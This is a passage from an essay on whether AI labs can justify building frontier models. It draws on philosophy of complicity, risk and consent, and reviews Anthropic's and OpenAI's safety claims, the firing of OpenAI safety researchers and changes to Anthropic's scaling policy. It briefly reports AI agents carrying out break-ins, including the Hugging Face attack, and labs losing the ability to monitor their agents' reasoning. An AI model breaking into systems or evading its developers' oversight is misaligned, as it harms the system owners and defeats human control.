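His departure did not stop the project, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August. But leaving freed him to spend the rest of his life working with other scientists to abolish nuclear weapons. Glover thought people overlook this kind of side effect.

Schindler ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the German army, and he used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. MacAskill points out that he ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill thinks most of us would say Schindler was right to stay, even if he could have escaped and saved a much smaller number of people from abroad.

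Schindler controlled his factory, so he could subvert it. The German army got less from him than it would have from a replacement, and his workers survived because he was there. Rotblat had no such control over the Manhattan Project. While he stayed, his skill helped it succeed, and he could not decide what the US army would do with the bomb.

In this respect a frontier lab is more like Rotblat than Schindler, who did good by doing his official job badly. A lab has to do its job well to have any influence. If Anthropic deliberately trained weak models, it would lose the customers, recruits and political attention that its case for staying depends on. It does hold back in some ways, such as delaying Mythos and blocking some biology, which makes its products less dangerous but doesn't make its research on stronger models less effective. An employee who secretly sabotaged that research would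 be closer to Schindler, but tampering with systems that nobody fully understands would create its own dangers.

Rotblat's story also shows that a justification that depends on a rival can stop applying. He stayed because Germany might get the bomb and left when he learned that it would not. AI labs cannot say that their rivals have given up, so they can still use the same justification. But Rotblat worked on the bomb for months after his reason no longer held, because he did not yet know that Germany would not get it. A lab that builds only because others are building therefore has to keep checking whether they still are.

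### Complicity

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person complicit in someone else's wrongdoing. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Christopher Kutz (2010) holds that taking part intentionally is enough. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 planes, and the fires probably killed 35,000 civilians. The same number would have died if one plane had stayed at home, so every crewman could truthfully say that he had made no difference. Kutz holds each of them accountable anyway, because each meant to play his part in what they did together. A crewman may owe regret, some honest self-examination and an account of what he did without being guilty of murder.

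If Kutz is right, people who take part in a wrong are accountable for their part even if someone else would have taken their place. But his principle applies only when the group does something wrong or harmful. Critics of the labs still have to show that building stronger models is wrong.

A safety researcher who makes Claude or GPT better behaved also makes it easier to sell, and the revenue helps pay for stronger models. Even so, safety researchers sometimes describe their work as separate from the race to build them. Kutz argues against this kind of claim with a case that Pauer-Studer retells in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on a technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger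 project.

Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, because people who are good at deceiving themselves can comfortably believe such descriptions. She would ask whether a person's account of the job fits the institution's rules and aims. For a safety researcher who claims to be a check on the lab, that depends on things outsiders can investigate, such as whether her findings have ever delayed a model and whether she may publish unfavorable ones. If neither is true, the researcher is working on product development, whatever her job title.

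Kutz's account is less useful for judging what one lab contributes to another's conduct. The bomber crews had a common plan, but Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, and neither intends to take part in the other's work.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin base complicity on causal contribution instead in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In a 2017 summary with the same title, they distinguish accomplices, who contribute to a wrong that someone else commits, from people who commit a wrong together and are each fully responsible for it. A lab cannot be a mere accomplice in building its own models. It may be an accomplice to its rivals if it shows them which methods work or, as Anthropic may have done in 2022, frightens them into launching early.

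*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R stands for responsibility, which depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to. B is how bad the wrong is. C is the size of the contribution, taking into account how essential it was, how close it was to the harm and how easily it could be reversed. S is how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery but bears no blame, because R is 0.

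Suppose a lab's project is wrong and a safety researcher there opposes the race. She chose the job and knows what the company does, so R is 1. If, for illustration, B is 10, C is 0.2 and S is 0, her blame is 2. If she comes to want her lab to win and S rises to 5, her blame rises to 7. A colleague who trains the models and has adopted the company's plan would probably count as a joint wrongdoer, and the formula does not cover joint wrongdoers.

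Nobody can measure these quantities, and the formula gives odd results when the possible harm is extinction. B is then so large that the formula assigns a lot of blame to anyone who contributes even slightly, including a customer who pays $20 a month for a chatbot.

Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to wrongdoing can be the right thing to do if there is no other way to achieve some greater good, but that it is still wrong. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* describes the case that opens their book. In a poor, war-torn country, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. Her advice made a terrible act somewhat less harmful without giving anyone permission to commit it. The case is far uglier than anything at an AI company, but her advice expressed the same kind of conditional duty that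 critics accept when they say that a lab should build carefully if it builds at all.

If the safety researcher could do the same work at a university or at METR, she would not meet the condition that there be no other way, and the good her work does would not justify helping a lab that she thinks is acting wrongly. She has a much better case if the work requires access that only employees have.

### Risking lives without asking

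A driver who speeds past a school wrongs the children even if he hits nobody. Critics can make the same complaint about the labs without predicting that anyone will die, because imposing a serious risk on people may itself wrong them.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI development to a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. Häggström writes that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives GPT-5 might put at risk. The objection holds although OpenAI released the model the next day and no catastrophe followed, because the passengers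 would have been right to refuse even if the car would have landed safely.

Häggström accepts that no activity is free of risk. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson's is 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

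The Manhattan Project took a gamble of this kind. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some of its physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The people in charge still went ahead with the test without knowing, as physicists now do, that the atmosphere could not catch fire.

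Doctors may not take such risks with patients who have not given informed consent. Häggström explains why this rule is hard to extend to a whole population. Giving every person a veto would block any project that affects many people. If the majority decided instead, those who were outvoted could not opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be inappropriate to call that informed consent. Häggström suggests democratic consent as a substitute. He has in mind elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it, but he saw nothing like that in 2025.

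An election in one country would still leave most people out. Americans, for example, make up about 4% of the world's population. Congress could authorise Anthropic and OpenAI to take risks with American lives, but it has no obvious right to authorise risks to people in India or Brazil. An agreement among many governments would be a better substitute, although plenty of governments do not represent their people.

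A lab might argue that people would consent to its work if asked, as surgeons presume when they operate on an unconscious patient. By MacAskill's test, well-informed people would agree if the lab's presence lowered their risk. But surgeons presume consent because the patient cannot answer, whereas people can be asked about AI. A lab that presumes their agreement also relies on its own estimate of the risk, which they may not share. Their answer also depends on the alternatives, since someone might prefer a race that includes Anthropic to one that doesn't, but prefer no race to either.

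### A line against building it

In 2025 two people who both feared extinction from AI argued online about whether reducing the risk could justify helping to build it. The critic said it was wrong to build technology that will probably kill people. If several gangs are planning to murder Bob, the critic argued, nobody may join in with a plan that is slightly less likely to succeed. The critic added that people are bad at predicting the consequences of breaking such rules, especially when they have something to gain, and that a civilisation that destroyed itself in this kind of race should obviously have forbidden competing to build the machine.

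The defender, who was arguing for strategies like Anthropic's and not for everything the company had done, replied that murder is different. A would-be murderer who holds back normally spares the victim, but if a lab holds back, another may build the system and everyone may die anyway. The defender would condemn a lab that was the only one able to cause extinction, because it could remove the danger by stopping, but thought that when no lab can remove the danger alone, each should do whatever lowers the risk most.

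The defender and the critic tested this idea on other cases. The defender said a surgeon may attempt a dangerous operation on a dying patient, and the critic answered that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. The defender opposed unilateral nuclear disarmament, but the critic thought it might be the ethical choice if nuclear winter really threatened humanity's existence.

Jim's case counts against an absolute ban on taking part, because the man he would kill would die anyway, and even Williams thinks Jim should probably do it. But Williams adds that the men against the wall are begging Jim to accept, and most of the people the labs endanger have made no such request. Jim also hears the captain's threat directly, while a lab has to predict what its rivals would do without it. The defender's reply therefore shows that abstaining can be pointless, but a lab needs more than that to justify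 taking part as Jim can.

Even the critic allowed that building something this dangerous might be only morally murky. The company would have to tell everyone loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine and that they should shut its industry down, and lobby hard for that to happen. Another participant compared such a warning to asking for consent. Anthropic has done some of this by calling for a coordinated way to pause and proposing legal speed limits, but it has not asked the public to shut the industry down.

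### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, where he wrote at length about how AI might escape human control. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and values. Shortly before the move, he published an explanation of his decision. He spoke only for himself and conceded most of what the critics say.

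Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important role in it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thought no lab had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning a plan that a prudent and coordinated civilisation would accept. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find, which came down to hoping that the problem is easier than it looks, or getting weaker AI systems to solve it in a hurry.

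He did not think medical and economic benefits could justify the gamble. He thought even selfish people would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learned more about safety. The only viable justification he saw for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else would build it anyway, but he added that people can use this as a bad excuse, for instance when they mainly want to be involved. He wrote that the real solution is for the world to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers understand far better how to do it safely.

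Carlsmith thought that a wiser world would not allow any of the labs to do what they are doing, but that this does not mean Anthropic should shut down on its own. A lab at the frontier can do useful things, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right regulation. He believed that these probably outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also thought that someone could rightly work at a company that is harmful on balance if their own work there did more good than harm. He could imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

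Carlsmith is right that a person can support a ban on every lab and still oppose one lab's departure, because the ban would remove a danger that the departure might barely reduce. But his position leaves Anthropic with only one justification, that its participation leads to a better outcome, and the strength of that justification depends on the evidence about what rivals would do. Carlsmith's own evidence was mostly a thought experiment in which he imagined the industry with and without Anthropic and felt worse about the version without it. He also planned to accept shares in the company, at least at first, and acknowledged that they could distort his judgement.

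His view of his own job is close to Lepora and Goodin's view of complicity. He thinks Anthropic is imposing a risk no company should be able to impose, but that helping Anthropic may still be the best thing he can do.

### Acting as every lab should act

Some people reach a stricter conclusion than Carlsmith by asking what a lab would want all similar labs to do. The best-known version of this idea comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*. He invited twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma in which each made a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that applied against all nineteen others. They could not consult one another. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one player defected, that player would earn $5 and the other nothing.

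As in any prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays better whatever the others do, but each of the twenty players gets $19 if they all defect and $57 if they all cooperate. Hofstadter argued that perfectly rational players would cooperate. If reason alone determines the answer, everyone in the same position will reach the same one, just as two children in different states get the same result when they divide 507 by 13. Either all the players will then cooperate or all will defect, and each does better if all cooperate. He called this way of thinking superrationality. Most of his friends were not persuaded. Of the first seven whose answers he describes, five defected, and one of the two who cooperated had tossed a coin.

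A superrational lab would slow down, because it wants every lab like it to slow down. Carlsmith replies that some current and potential competitors apparently intend to charge ahead whatever anyone else does. They do not reason as Anthropic does, so Anthropic slowing down would not be evidence that they would too.

The payoffs used earlier for two labs show how similar the rivals would need to be. Suppose that Lab B slows with probability p if Lab A slows, and with probability q if Lab A races. Slowing is then worth 3p to Lab A, and racing is worth

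4q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 3q

Lab A does better by slowing if p minus q is more than 1/3. If p is 60% and q is 20%, it should slow. If p is 30% and q is still 20%, it should race. If the rival will race regardless, p and q are equal, and Carlsmith's reply is correct.

But if three labs reason alike and a fourth does not, the three might still do better by slowing down together while the fourth carries on. In Gan's model they probably would, because each lab that slows becomes less likely to start a catastrophe. In the worked example, where a single system determines the outcome, slowing down might only let the least cautious lab determine it.

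The leading labs may also be more alike than Carlsmith assumed. The heads of three rival labs endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing the frontier, although endorsing an essay doesn't require a lab to change anything it does.

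## Whether building stronger models undermines a lab's safety claims

Critics often tell the labs that nobody can believe AI is dangerous and still build it. This criticism combines four complaints: that the labs contradict themselves, that they don't mean what they say, that money has distorted their judgement, and that their involvement makes a dangerous project look respectable. Any one of these could be true of a lab without the others being true.

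The complaints about Anthropic also apply to OpenAI and Meta, which are also still building stronger models. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman posted that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence.

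### Inconsistency

A lab can believe AI is dangerous and still build stronger models without contradicting itself. AI may be dangerous, others may be about to build it, and a careful lab may improve the outcome. All three can be true together, and if one is false, the lab has made a factual mistake rather than a logical one. Anthropic defends its decision to build AI in much this way, and in a passage quoted by Lawfare it denies that there is a contradiction. The reasoning is similar to that of firefighters who burn a strip of forest in the path of a wildfire to deprive it of fuel.

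A lab that says it builds stronger models only because its rivals do would contradict itself if it sped up while they were slowing down, or fought a rule that would bind them all. Similarly, a fire crew that burns a strip of forest to stop a wildfire couldn't give that reason if no wildfire were approaching, or if it burned ten times as much forest as it needed to.

Such a lab should also welcome a pause that included everyone, but it isn't clear that Dario Amodei would. In November he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first is about rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. If he would not, his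 position is still consistent, but it depends mostly on his belief that AI can be built safely. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who says the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, seems much less confident of that. If the company acts on the more hopeful view, it should tell outsiders why it prefers that view.

A Bloomberg columnist in Mint calls Anthropic's reasoning circular and unfalsifiable, arguing that if slowing down always lets less cautious developers catch up, nothing can ever make the company stop. This objection is stronger than the charge that the company is inconsistent. To answer it, Anthropic has to say what evidence would change its mind, and Amodei's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely doesn't specify any.

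### Insincerity

Some sceptics think the warnings are marketing. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's first essay on pacing the frontier came ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The blog admits it can't prove the timing was planned. Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that almost any warning would fall close to one or the other. Amodei had also been working on AI's risks since 2016, long before Anthropic existed.

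Economists have a more useful test of sincerity, the costly signal, which Michael Spence introduced in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A costly signal is an act that would not pay for someone who did not mean it. Suppose that a safety measure costs a company C and brings it R in reputation, legal protection and other business advantages. A company that also cares about safety for its own sake values the measure at a further S. An insincere company adopts the measure only if R is greater than C, while a sincere one adopts it if R + S is greater than C. The measure therefore tells outsiders something only when

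R < C < R + S

If R is 3 and S is 4, both companies adopt a measure that costs 2, only the sincere company adopts one that costs 5, and neither adopts one that costs 8. Losses that somebody else imposes are not evidence of a company's motives. In June 2026, for example, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which was expensive.

Amodei answered Nathan Calvin's nine complaints by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. The table below sorts his examples, which thezvi reprints. The costs come largely from Amodei's account, and the other motives are ones a sceptic could reasonably suspect.

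| Amodei's example | Cost to Anthropic | Another possible motive | Effect on the speed of its own capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk, little money | A say in rules it would have to follow | None directly |
| Strict biological safeguards | Lost customers in biomedicine | Avoiding blame for an attack | None |
| Keeping Mythos-class models from general release, February to June | Sales and part of its lead | Avoiding blame for hacking | Little, since it had the models itself |
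| Calling for government power to block releases | Political attacks | The power would cover rivals too | Some, if it became law |
| Its public dispute with the Pentagon in February | Risk of serious damage to the company | Reputation with staff and customers | None |
| Supporting controls on chip exports to China | Friction with partners it depends on | Holding back Chinese competitors | None |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Revenue | Protecting its models from imitation | None |
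| Publishing detailed reports on AI's risks | Staff time and some embarrassment | Reputation and legal duties | None |

Anthropic's biological safeguards are probably the best evidence of its sincerity. Any lab wants to avoid helping a terrorist, but some competitors use looser filters, which suggests that business reasons alone don't justify filters as strict as Anthropic's.

The Mythos delay is good evidence too, though harder to interpret. Anthropic offered the models only to selected partners, for work on defence against hacking, and Amodei says many companies secured their systems as a result. He thinks selling the models to everyone would have been much more profitable. But a company that sold a powerful hacking tool to everyone could expect lawsuits and a government crackdown, and if Anthropic was short of chips, it would have lost less by limiting the number of customers. According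 to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group still got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

Support for regulation is weaker evidence because companies sometimes benefit from the rules they ask for. Amodei pointed out that a threshold in California's law exempts startups, as Nextgov reported, which makes the law an odd choice for a company trying to keep newcomers out. In August he argued that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. David Sacks answered that wealthy industry groups often get governments to write the rules they want, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Both descriptions fit many laws, so the specific rules a company asks for are more informative than its general support for regulation.

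Calvin's complaints can be sorted in the same way.

| Calvin's complaint | Cost or gain to Anthropic | Innocent explanation | Effect on the speed of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| An in-house chip team | An investment | Cheaper, more reliable supply | Raises it |
| $500 billion of computing deals | An investment | Customer demand | Raises it |
| Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks | Saves researchers' time | Ordinary use of its own product | Raises it |
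| Heavy computing spending on faster AI research | An investment | Some of the research may help safety | Raises it |
| A safety policy without its earlier promises to slow or stop | Avoids a costly pause | Flexibility while rivals continue | Removes a brake |
| A weaker framework for complying with SB 53 | Less legal risk | Flexibility | Leaves internal use of models unrestricted |
| The letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins | Less blame, until the company retreated | An honest mistake | None directly |
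| "You can't do safety from second place" | None | A clumsy defence of its influence | Gives a reason to race |
| The draft federal bill | Fewer state rules | Distrust of the present government | Sets a high bar for halting a model |

Nearly all of Calvin's complaints concern speed, while hardly any of Amodei's examples do, so both men can be right. Anthropic may have made real sacrifices to prevent misuse of its models while doing almost everything it could to build the next ones faster. Strict biological filters, for example, do not address concerns about recursive self-improvement.

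Amodei partly defends the first four items by saying they predate his call for a slower pace. The dates support him on the chips, since Anthropic had confirmed that project by 5 August (SiliconANGLE, *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip*, 2026) and his essay appeared on 12 September. But a company that changes its mind about pace can also change its spending. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development, and estimates that less than a third went on serving customers. The company's filing also described about $800 billion in contracts for chips.

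The draft bill weakens one of Amodei's own examples, his call for government power to block releases. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Human extinction is easily large enough to qualify, but the requirement that the risk be imminent is a problem. Hubinger worries about models that today's models will help to build, and by the time that danger is imminent, a judge may be too late to stop it.

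Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing proposal in Congress. Bullock added that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they expected a president to use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had some grounds for that fear, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against anyone.

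In November, Anthropic took its first costly steps that clearly bear on how fast it develops models. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, and the company reported moving more than 100 employees from capability work to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

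Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, which makes the announcement less new but more credible, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties. The blog also notes that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day. A company may gain more in reputation from a six-week delay than it loses by waiting. A longer delay, with dates confirmed by an outside evaluator, would be much better evidence.

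### Money and judgement

Sincere people can still reach conclusions that suit them. The case for building depends on guesses about how fast rivals would advance and how safe the lab's own systems will be, and nobody can check those guesses precisely enough to rule out wishful thinking.

The commentator Charles Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, values Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion at its stock offering. At that price, an employee who owns 0.001% of the company has $15 million in shares. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that staff have promised shares worth billions, which the company matches.

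Such pledges make greed a less likely motive but leave much of the conflict of interest in place. If a founder with $10 billion of shares pledges 80% of them to charity, a decision that halves the share price costs the founder $1 billion and the charities $4 billion. A founder who cares about those charities has a strong reason to want the company to grow, and will feel much better about wanting it than one who plans to keep the money.

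Some employees deny that their shares affect them. In a discussion of Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, one who holds equity wrote that they hardly ever thought about its value when arguing inside the company for commercially costly measures. They believed that their friends at work and the security of a high-status job biased them far more. Another participant replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had no particular reason to take their word for it. The employee may well be right about the shares, in which case paying staff in cash would remove only part of the problem, because friendships and job security would still bias them.

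Departures can bias a company even if money doesn't change anyone's mind. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he left Anthropic, which is good evidence that equity doesn't determine everyone's decisions. His departure also meant that Anthropic had one fewer employee who thought it was acting irresponsibly. If people who reach that conclusion tend to leave, those who remain will increasingly agree with each other.

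Anthropic's governance protects it from outside shareholders better than from its own leaders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else through a single share owned by their holding company. They can give away their wealth without losing that vote, which ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Public investors therefore can't vote to make Anthropic go faster. But they can still sell their shares, and the company has to pay for its chips whether it slows down or not. The trustees are best placed to resist a conclusion that suits the company, but they depend on the company for much of their information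 about it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A lab's judgement also depends on whether its staff feel able to disagree. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was METR's main contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

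Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies doing. In their joint letter, the three researchers say he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that they feared the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

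In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. It says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and that staff debate safety every day. OpenAI doesn't say what the breach was, on the grounds that employment matters are private.

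The researchers' earlier public posts give each side some support. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes both. OpenAI had evidently tolerated strong criticism before the firings, but it then dismissed three prominent critics at once, all of whom had worked on its most sensitive safety problems.

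Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull away from METR has come only partly true, since METR still got a limited agreement with the company. But whatever OpenAI's motive was, the effect on other employees is the same. A researcher who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid doing it, so the safest course is to talk less to evaluators. OpenAI could reduce employees' fear without publishing private details by letting someone independent examine the evidence and report whether it supports the company's account.

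### Making the race look respectable

In a 2025 debate that Albergotti describes, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira accused Anthropic of "tractability washing", meaning that it makes an unsolved problem look manageable. He accepted that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried about alignment, but said that the company's decision to build AI makes it look acceptable for anybody to do so.

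The charge fits Anthropic's stated strategy rather well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has tried to show that a lab can build carefully and succeed commercially. That is a useful lesson for the industry if alignment is tractable, but if it isn't, investors and governments may draw a false conclusion about superintelligence from a profitable, well-behaved Claude. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said in a debate with Shapira that Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem, but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

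Defenders can answer that safety warnings are most persuasive when they come from people inside the labs. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says that safety concerns went mainstream after Coxon's resignation. Hubinger's agreement mattered too, because he was criticising an enterprise that paid him. Wang guessed that 8–10% of all frontier lab employees signed the petition asking Washington to pace AI development. A petition from the same number of academics would have been much easier for politicians to ignore.

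But insiders are credible when they speak as individuals against their own interests, and that credibility doesn't automatically extend to their companies. When Amodei called for a slower pace, China's state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto. Many Americans suspected a marketing ploy before the stock offering. A company that was not competing would have been less open to either suspicion, though it might also have had a smaller audience.

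Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's presence has done more to reassure people or to alarm them. The company could raise more alarm by stating, as its own position, Carlsmith's view that no lab has an adequate plan for superintelligence. Amodei gives people a reason to be reassured when he calls a pause undesirable.

### Hypocrisy

Wilcox calls it staggering hypocrisy that Amodei warns of doom while his company builds and sells frontier models. But hypocrites break rules they preach to others, and Amodei preaches care and a slower pace. He has never preached that nobody should build AI. The accusation is stronger where Anthropic falls short of what he does preach. In June, for example, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Four months later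 it was circulating the draft bill, which critics thought too weak to justify overriding state laws.

Philosophers usually say that hypocrites lose their standing to blame others. A man who cheats on his taxes may be right that his neighbour shouldn't, but the neighbour can fairly reply that the man is in no position to complain. R. Jay Wallace explains why in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010). People who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct by the same standard. Hypocrites instead expose others to disapproval while sparing themselves, as if their own interest in avoiding it counted for more, and so fail to treat other people as equals.

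On this account, a lab can keep some of its standing by being honest about its own faults. In his September essay, Amodei described the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack as a fanatically devoted collective and admitted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes both remarks. His criticism of a rival seems fair, though it would have been hypocritical without the admission.

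Unlike blame, a warning can be true no matter who gives it. Cigarettes are no safer if the doctor who warns against them smokes. A patient might wonder whether the doctor believes the warning, but the doctor may be addicted, and there is better evidence about cigarettes than the doctor's habit. Likewise, people can learn something about Amodei from his conduct, but very little about superintelligence. Wilcox treats the danger as science fiction partly because the company that describes it is getting rich. That would be a good argument only if the company were the sole source of the warning, but Coxon gave up money to give the same warning, and many researchers outside the labs share the concern.

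Hypocrisy does matter when people who can't check a lab's work decide how far to trust it, because a company that has broken its promises gives them a reason to want verification instead of assurances. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Amodei partly agrees, since he wrote in November that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution".

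## Promises to stop and the conditions attached to them

A lab that would stop if its models became too dangerous puts other people's lives at less risk than one that would keep going, even if both do the same work today. Outsiders can't know what a lab will do later, so they have to judge it by what it promises and what might hold it to the promise. The leading labs have made several promises to stop, most of which depend on what rivals do.

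### Professor Procrastinate

In "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, though only his own habits prevent him. If he declines, the editor will find somebody less qualified who will write it.

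Possibilists think the professor ought to agree to write the review, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to decline, because if he accepted, the editor would get no review. Critics object that actualism lets the professor use his own laziness to get out of a job. Actualism also oddly implies that he ought to accept and write the review, yet ought not to accept.

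"Enter the race, then stop before it gets too dangerous" is a plan of the same kind. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful lab stays out, 14% if it enters and stops at the danger point, and 24% if it enters and doesn't stop. A possibilist would tell the lab to enter and then stop. An actualist would want to know whether it really would stop. If s is the probability that it would, the risk from entering is

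s × 14% + (1 − s) × 24%

which is below 20% only if s is more than 40%.

Actualism, which judges a choice by what the agent would actually do afterward, seems the better guide here, because strangers would be harmed if the lab failed to stop. An editor who knows that a professor tends not to finish his reviews would ask someone else. But a lab can make itself more likely to stop by publicly promising that it will, just as the professor could make himself more likely to write the review by asking the editor to announce it in the next issue.

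### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined danger levels called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company promised to pause if it was about to reach one of these levels before its safeguards were ready. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised that it would neither build nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

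The changes below are the ones that bear most on when Anthropic would stop, or on who could check.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define each level's tests one level in advance |
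| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise to pause and separates its own plans from its advice to the industry |
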